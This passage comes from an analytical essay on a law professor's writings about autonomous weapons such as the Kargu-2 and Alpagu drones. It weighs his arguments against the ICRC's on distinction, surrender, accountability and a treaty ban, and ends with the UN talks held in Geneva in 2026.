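Nasu's solution was to restrict where the drone operates. If commanders send it only to places where they expect no civilians, and take all feasible precautions to make sure that none are there, it no longer has to distinguish fighters from civilians. Commanders have made the main legal judgement before launch, so using the drone can comply with the principle of distinction even if it has no link to an operator.

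This works in theory, and the ICRC accepts part of it. In an August 2021 statement, which Rešlová also reprints, the ICRC said that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for limited periods, in areas without civilians and under close supervision. But it saw growing military interest in using them for longer, over larger areas and in cities. It wanted binding limits on time and place, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC would thus prohibit an autonomous Kargu-2 even in an empty area, where Nasu would allow it.

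Bode and Watts give reasons to doubt that the limits would hold. They studied 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertised 18 of them for use in populated areas. The anti-personnel models could fly for 15 minutes to six hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. STM gives the Kargu's range as 10 kilometres, so it can reach any point in an area of more than 300 square kilometres. A commander can set it to search a small part of that area, but civilians may enter that part after launch, and a drone without a data link can't receive an order to stop. The Libyan offensive ran along the coast, where most Libyans live.

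Nasu can correctly reply that the law already forbids a commander to launch the drone if civilians are likely to be there, but civilians still depend on the commander's information and good faith. The commentator at UNIDIR expected the first users of such weapons to be forces that would risk using unreliable technology and cared little about the harm.

### Recognising people who are out of the fight

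Even if a drone is restricted to an area without civilians, it must spare fighters who are hors de combat. Nasu conceded that image processing may fail to detect that a fighter is unconscious, ill or bleeding internally. A drone can more easily detect that a fighter has dropped a weapon, but some fighters who want to surrender can't get rid of theirs.

Nasu thought the issue might have arisen in Libya, where the drones reportedly pursued retreating troops. Under the law, retreat alone does not protect troops from attack, but those in a rout are likely to include many who are wounded or ready to surrender. Nasu argued that a commander who uses a drone knowing that it can't spare such people may in effect be ordering that there be no quarter, meaning no survivors, which the law strictly prohibits.

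This concession may have wider consequences than Nasu acknowledged. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had warned in 2013 that robots would struggle to tell whether someone was wounded or surrendering. If no drone can reliably tell, it is hard to see how a commander could lawfully send one after people without supervision, even in a desert with no civilians. Armies lawfully use artillery shells, which can't recognise a surrender either, but a gunner aims at a position the enemy is using, while the drone chooses an individual after launch, perhaps one who is already lying wounded. Nasu left the technical question open, and it seems to be the weakest point in his case for unsupervised use.

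### Is humanity already part of the law?

Some critics object even to autonomous weapons that obey every rule, arguing that a machine can't show compassion or respect human dignity. Nasu replied that many munitions already strike people with no human supervision at the moment of impact. Attackers have always looked for ways to hit the enemy from further away, and distance had already made it difficult to consider each victim as an individual. For that reason, he argued, states built humanity into the law of armed conflict through rules that balance it objectively against military necessity, regardless of the attacker's feelings.

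Nasu then compared a drone that accurately picks out fighters with long-range artillery that hits them en masse and harms more bystanders. He said it was up to critics to explain why the drone should be considered less humane. He also argued briefly that commanders remain accountable and that a treaty ban would not help.

Heyns had already offered an explanation in the 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. He thought it might be inherently wrong to let robots decide whom to kill, even if they complied with the law and saved lives overall. In his view, a human being should make that decision and bear moral responsibility for each death. Heyns also cited the Martens Clause, a long-standing rule that invokes "the principle of humanity". The clause suggests that the law's idea of humanity is wider than its specific rules on targeting. Nasu did not discuss the clause in the essay.

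The artillery comparison is a good answer to anyone who claims that a human must consider every victim individually, since armies have never met that standard. It is less effective against the ICRC's version of the objection. A gunner chooses the place and time of an attack, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon chooses neither the specific target nor the precise moment. The law of targeting alone can't settle whether that difference matters morally. Nasu showed that the critics need to explain more clearly what they mean by dignity, though they may still be able to do so.

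### The Alpagu and the weapons review

On 18 June 2021, STM's Alpagu, a fixed-wing attack drone weighing less than two kilograms, reportedly hit its target in a test. In a July essay for Duke University's Lawfire blog, *The Alpagu Autonomous Attack Drone*, Nasu considered how a state should review the weapon. States have no standard method for weapons reviews, but customary international law binds all of them to two tests, on indiscriminate effects and unnecessary suffering, which Nasu had already applied to nano-weapons.

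Whether the Alpagu is indiscriminate depends on its ability to recognise targets, and Nasu thought the answer might vary with the situation. Besides restricting the area, an army could program the drone to attack a narrower group of people than the law allows, for example only those who are firing weapons. This would also help with the hors de combat problem, because someone who is still shooting has not surrendered.

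Nasu divided the drone's mistakes into systematic and random errors. A systematic error comes from the design or from how the weapon interacts with its surroundings. For instance, if developers trained the software on pictures taken in bright sunlight, it might regularly misidentify people in shadow. Engineers can correct this kind of error, or commanders can allow for it by using the drone only at midday. Random errors follow no such pattern and are harder to control.

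A soldier must believe, on reasonable grounds, that a target is lawful. Nasu, citing Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson, wrote that AI shifts the standard from belief to a measurable probability. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) develops a similar argument. Nobody has settled what error rate is acceptable, and Nasu warned that field tests alone don't produce enough reliable data. By a standard statistical calculation, testers would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that a drone misidentifies fewer than one target in a thousand, and the result would hold only for conditions like those of the trials.

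Such conditions are rare in war, which is the strongest objection to relying on a review. The ICRC wants to ban any autonomous weapon whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Nasu's approach leaves more to the reviewers, who must work out where the drone is reliable enough and tell commanders not to use it elsewhere. If they can't do that from the available data, the two approaches lead to much the same result.

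To assess whether the Alpagu causes unnecessary suffering, Nasu compared it with weapons that states have already banned. The closest are explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, which states banned in the nineteenth century. The ban now applies specifically to those designed to explode on hitting a human body. The Alpagu may have a similar effect on its victim, but it is heavier and seems to explode beside the target rather than on impact. Nasu concluded that it may be lawful "for reasons of legal technicality". If engineers shrink such drones below 400 grams, only the type of fuse will distinguish them from the banned projectiles.

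This brought Nasu back to the weapons law paradox of 2015, with a real drone as the example. The Alpagu may be lawful although it leaves its target no chance of survival, but it would be unlawful if it released a disabling chemical. Nasu's earlier work weakens this contrast somewhat. As Aitken and Nasu had pointed out, a technology that only disables a healthy adult may kill someone else, and a drone can't check its target's medical history.

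Nasu expected smaller drones that could attack many targets in swarms, though he thought jamming and lasers might reduce their advantage. According to STM (2026), a swarm of 20 Kargu drones under a single operator found and attacked its targets with live warheads at a Turkish military exercise on 20 May 2026. Güleryüz, who had stressed the operator's button in 2021, described the attack as the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". STM has exported the Kargu to 15 countries.

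## West Point: work with engineers and the case against banning autonomous weapons (since 2021)

Nasu joined West Point as a professor of law in September 2021, three months after the Kargu-2 essay. According to the Lieber Institute's *Announcement* (2021), he would support the institute's projects and spend "a significant portion of his time" on robotics and AI with the academy's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. The notice quotes him describing himself as an "unorthodox legal realist and pragmatist". In Inside West Point's *Artificial Intelligence on the Modern Battlefield* (2023), a podcast hosted by the academy's dean, Nasu said he moved because the chance to work on AI and the law of armed conflict together was "too good an opportunity to miss".

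Nasu is now in West Point's Department of Law and Philosophy. The Lieber Institute lists him as a senior faculty fellow, and West Point also lists him as a visiting research fellow at the University of Reading in England.

### Turning legal rules into technical ones

Two days after the announcement, the institute published Nasu's *LAWS Debate at the United Nations* (2021), about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). A UN group of governmental experts was discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose protocols restrict landmines, blinding lasers and some other weapons. Nasu thought that more debate about definitions, accountability and human control would not break the deadlock. He wanted the experts to work out in technical terms what the existing rules require of a machine, and suggested three places to start.

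On accuracy, Nasu returned to the Alpagu essay's idea of a measurable standard of reliability, but didn't say how high it should be. Canada wanted a "high degree" of reliability, but Nasu, citing Finland, warned that holding autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than other weapons could encourage armies to keep using older, less precise ones.

Another was surrender. If engineers programmed a drone to spare anyone who drops a rifle, enemy fighters could drop their rifles, wait for the drone to leave and pick them up again. Tricking only a machine would generally not count as perfidy, which requires the death, injury or, for some states, capture of a person. Nasu suggested that states develop a universally recognised way of surrendering that machines could detect, along with some means of taking the person out of action. But states disagree even about the white flag. In a position paper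 discussed below, the ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

The last problem was safeguards, which could make a weapon destroy itself, disarm its warhead or steer away if it detected civilians or if the expected harm to them passed a set limit. The CCW's rules already require some landmines to destroy or deactivate themselves, and Nasu thought states might well agree on a similar duty for autonomous weapons. But he considered it "premature (and unnecessary)" to discuss a new treaty without research on all three problems.

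### The article against a ban

Nasu took a harder line in *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, an article he wrote with Colonel Christopher Korpela for the Council on Foreign Relations. Korpela, a roboticist, directed West Point's Robotics Research Center and had testified at the UN talks as part of the US delegation. The article probably dates from June or July 2022. It mentions a general's remark of 25 May, a meeting of the UN experts due in July and a coming update of the Pentagon's guidance on autonomous weapons, which *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* places in 2023.

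Nasu and Korpela were arguing against the Stop Killer Robots campaign and its allies. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School had called for an outright ban in 2012, as Roe recounts in a teaching case for Virginia Tech. Human Rights Watch doubted that fully autonomous weapons could meet the standards of distinction and proportionality. Nasu and Korpela regarded this as a technical problem that needed a technical solution. They pointed out that the law already prohibits an autonomous weapon that behaves unpredictably, and that it is a war crime to use one knowing that it can't reliably be directed at lawful targets. They argued that a new treaty dealing only with indiscriminate or egregious uses would add nothing.

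The ICRC accepts much of this. It says in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, that existing law already rules out weapons whose effects the user can't predict or limit. But states disagree about what else the law requires, and the ICRC thinks a treaty would settle this. It also wants the treaty to go beyond existing law by banning all autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, in places without civilians. Nasu and Korpela's argument therefore works against a treaty that merely repeats existing law, but the ICRC is proposing new rules.

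Nasu and the ICRC disagree less about surrender than they appear to. The ICRC cites Nasu's 2021 post to support its view that an army may be denying quarter if it uses autonomous weapons that can't recognise people who are out of the fight. The ICRC concludes that states should ban such weapons, while Nasu concludes that engineers should improve them.

#### Who is accountable

Nasu and Korpela also denied that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. They argued that autonomous functions alone harm nobody. People decide whether to arm a machine, what munition it carries and where it operates, and each state remains accountable for those decisions.

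Critics usually mean a different gap, which concerns individuals as well as states. An article in The Jerusalem Post explains why each party may escape blame. Commanders can't fairly be blamed for mistakes they couldn't have foreseen, engineers may have finished their work decades earlier, and states rarely volunteer to take responsibility.

Suppose a drone passes its weapons review, a commander sends it to an area that seems empty of civilians, and it kills a shepherd. The state is responsible for the decision to send it. But the war crime Nasu and Korpela describe requires knowing that the weapon was unreliable, and this commander did not know that. If the commander also took adequate precautions, the state may not have broken the law either. The same can happen when a guided missile malfunctions or a soldier makes an honest mistake, so this gap in accountability isn't unique to autonomous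 weapons. They could widen it, though, if they often fail in ways nobody expected.

In its paper, the ICRC leaves accountability aside as a separate topic, but it agrees that the decision to attack is always a human one. It concludes from this that because users don't know whom or what the weapon will strike, they must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, for as long as it is active and wherever it can go. This duty would make it easier to blame a commander for a careless launch. Nasu and Korpela could hardly object to the principle, since their own argument also rests on the human decision to attack, but applying it strictly would rule out many of the missions for which armies want autonomy.

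#### Whether a ban would work

The article's political argument has held up best. Nasu and Korpela wrote that states regulate weapons only when they share an interest in doing so, and that those investing heavily in autonomy were unlikely to accept a ban. They argued that a treaty would either be too vague to matter or stifle useful technology. It would also bind only the states that joined, which might then face an enemy with faster and more accurate weapons.

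The ICRC concedes that military powers' reluctance has prevented anti-personnel mines from being eliminated completely. But it reports far fewer mine victims since most states agreed to ban the mines in 1997, which suggests that a treaty can be worthwhile without universal membership. It considers the most successful bans to be those adopted before armies had used the weapon, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. It may be too late for such an early ban on autonomous weapons, since STM's Kargu swarm has already attacked targets with live warheads at an exercise.

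#### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

Finally, Nasu and Korpela argued that a ban would itself be inhumane. Drones that share images from several sensors could check a target repeatedly and suspend the attack if civilians appeared. Because such drones get close to their targets, they need less explosive. Korpela later went further on the Inside West Point podcast, predicting that firing a traditional artillery round could be illegal in 20 years because nobody can recall the round once it is fired.

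The ICRC replies that technical features such as self-deactivation do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. If an army could feasibly use another weapon that reduces harm to civilians by letting a person intervene, the law may require it to do so. The enemy will also try to hack or deceive an autonomous weapon, which makes it less reliable in war than in tests.

Many of the benefits that Nasu and Korpela list don't require the machine to choose its own target. A drone with good cameras and a small warhead can be just as precise when a person approves the strike. They also praise AI as "an additional oversight tool" for people who select targets, but the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes software that only supports human decisions. The case for full autonomy is strongest where jamming has cut the link to the operator or where events move too fast for a person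 to respond.

In the Kargu-2 essay, Nasu and Korpela briefly answered the objection that machines can't make ethical choices by saying that armies already use lawful weapons that find their targets without human help. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly notes that a broad definition of autonomous weapons would include anti-radiation missiles and the guns that navies use to shoot down incoming missiles. But those weapons mostly attack objects, so they are weak precedents for a machine that selects people as targets.

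In the podcast, Nasu compared the campaigners to earlier critics of remotely piloted drones, who feared that operators would feel less than soldiers who kill at close range. He said researchers had since found the same emotional reactions in both groups. But drone pilots watch their targets, often for a long time, so this research is of little use in judging a weapon that nobody is watching when it strikes.

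Nasu joined the public debate because he believed democracies need the help of engineers. He cited Microsoft employees who had protested against supplying the US military with augmented-reality goggles. When the dean asked for the most valid criticism of military AI, Nasu did not name one, and said that people should consider the long process of human decision-making behind any system. Korpela did accept that algorithms could go wrong in a swarm and cause mass casualties, and said the answer was constant testing.

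### Rules of engagement for machines

Nasu and Korpela's joint research project took up the 2021 proposal to turn legal rules into technical parameters. It started from rules of engagement, which Nasu had discussed in the peacekeeping book. The two came up with the idea of writing something similar for machines in an informal conversation. They wanted parameters within the system's architecture that would limit what its autonomous functions could do. Nasu stressed that they did not mean to load the rulebooks of the law of armed conflict into a robot.

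Korpela's example was a checkpoint where a soldier and an autonomous system stand guard together. When someone approaches, both go through a checklist based on the rules of engagement. The machine can take more risks than the soldier because it has no life to lose, and it isn't affected by fear or fatigue. The rules might forbid it to use lethal force, but it could still carry out the earlier steps and leave the decision about lethal force to the soldier.

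The dean raised two difficulties. Rules of engagement contain policy, which changes often. A commander can brief soldiers on a new rule in minutes, but engineers would have to change and test the machine's parameters. If the change affects how the machine selects or attacks targets, the ICRC says that the state must also conduct a new weapons review. Adjustable settings could avoid some of this work if reviewers had approved the whole range beforehand.

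The other difficulty was distinction. Even people struggle to tell whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, so the dean doubted that a machine could. Korpela believed it was possible, but answered by describing the machine as the soldier's teammate. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy can be a lawful target. A camera would record the same behaviour in both cases. The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce such judgements to numerical values in a target profile.

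In the checkpoint version of the project, a soldier is present and makes the lethal decision. This version therefore largely avoids the objection, but it also offers little support for the unsupervised weapons that the 2022 article defended. A time limit, a boundary or a ban on lethal force is easy to program, unlike a parameter that means "civilian".

Others have had related ideas. A post republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes using rules of engagement as a flexible framework for regulating military AI, particularly where people and machines work together. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry, suggests that states may eventually need rules written for particular weapons instead of for their operators.

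In the podcast, released in August 2023, Korpela said that the two were working on a paper about rules of engagement. The paper does not seem to have appeared. Korpela had recently retired from the army, which may be part of the reason.

### Other writing since 2021

Nasu returned to the subject of drones in November 2023, during Israel's war against Hamas, with *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration*. Nova 2, made by the American company Shield AI, is a small drone that can navigate and map tunnels and buildings without GPS, communications or a pilot. Legion-X, made by the Israeli company Elbit Systems, controls several drones at once, and these can carry grenade-sized charges. Navigating without a pilot is not enough to make Nova 2 an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

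By then, forty-six states had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on the Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is not legally binding, and it is closer than a treaty to what Nasu considered achievable.

Most of Nasu's other posts from these years cover subjects other than AI. The Lieber Institute lists pieces on invisibility technology, on an International Court of Justice ruling about Iranian assets and, with Sean Watts, on the presumption of civilian status in the Pentagon's revised law of war manual. Nasu also wrote about electronic warfare with Robert Lawless. He examined the rules of engagement that Taiwan's military made public in July 2024 with Pei-Lun Tsai and Rob McLaughlin, his co-editor on the 2014 book on new technologies. In 2025 Nasu wrote about Taiwan's legal strategy against China and about neutrality in Asia, and published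 "The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict" in the *Minnesota Journal of International Law*, according to the Lieber Institute.

*Choice of Law in the Laws of War*, from June 2026, is about which body of rules applies to a military action, a question that comes before any of these topics. Nasu argued that lawyers often skip it. For example, many condemned Operation Epic Fury, the US military action against Iran, as a clear violation of the UN Charter without, in his view, fully considering whether the United States and Iran were already in an armed conflict. If they were, the law of armed conflict would govern the campaign, and the Charter would play a secondary role. The State Department's legal adviser had suggested something similar.

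Nasu did not endorse this position and called its merits open to debate. The position is risky because the Charter's limits mean little if a government can escape them by describing an attack as the latest episode in an old conflict. Nasu warned more generally that without shared guidance, states will pick whichever rules best justify their conduct.

Nasu also wrote about the destruction of property in war. Under the law of targeting, soldiers could burn down a farmhouse to clear a field of fire only if the house was a military objective. Nasu argued that the case instead falls under an older rule from the Hague Regulations, which allows the destruction if military necessity justifies it, even if the house had no military use. He and Evin Stovall accused the International Criminal Court of applying the wrong test in its judgment on Ali Kushayb, a commander of Sudan's Janjaweed militia. Nasu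 also criticised the Woomera Manual, a project he had helped to launch at Exeter, for "blindly" extending the rules for war on land to attacks on objects in space.

### The UN talks and Nasu's prediction

At the end of the 2023 podcast, Nasu predicted that in ten years few people would still see lethal autonomous weapons as an issue or seriously consider banning them. About a third of that time has passed, and so far events have gone against his prediction. On 2 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on such weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The American Society of International Law reports that Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (ASIL, 2025). The resolution mentions the possibility of banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others.

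The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian's account, says more than 100 states wanted new law. But the CCW works by consensus among its 128 members, and Russia blocked formal negotiations, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

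On 21 November, after overnight talks, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement in 2026.

This outcome supports what Nasu and Korpela wrote in 2022 about the military powers, but not the prediction that interest in a ban would fade. The demand has changed somewhat, since many states and the ICRC now want to prohibit certain autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that governments should abandon the "ban or bust" view.

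The prediction could still come true by 2033 if autonomous weapons become so common that governments stop trying to prohibit them. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups have urged states to act before that happens. If the CCW fails again in 2028, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves, though Russia and the United States would probably not take part.
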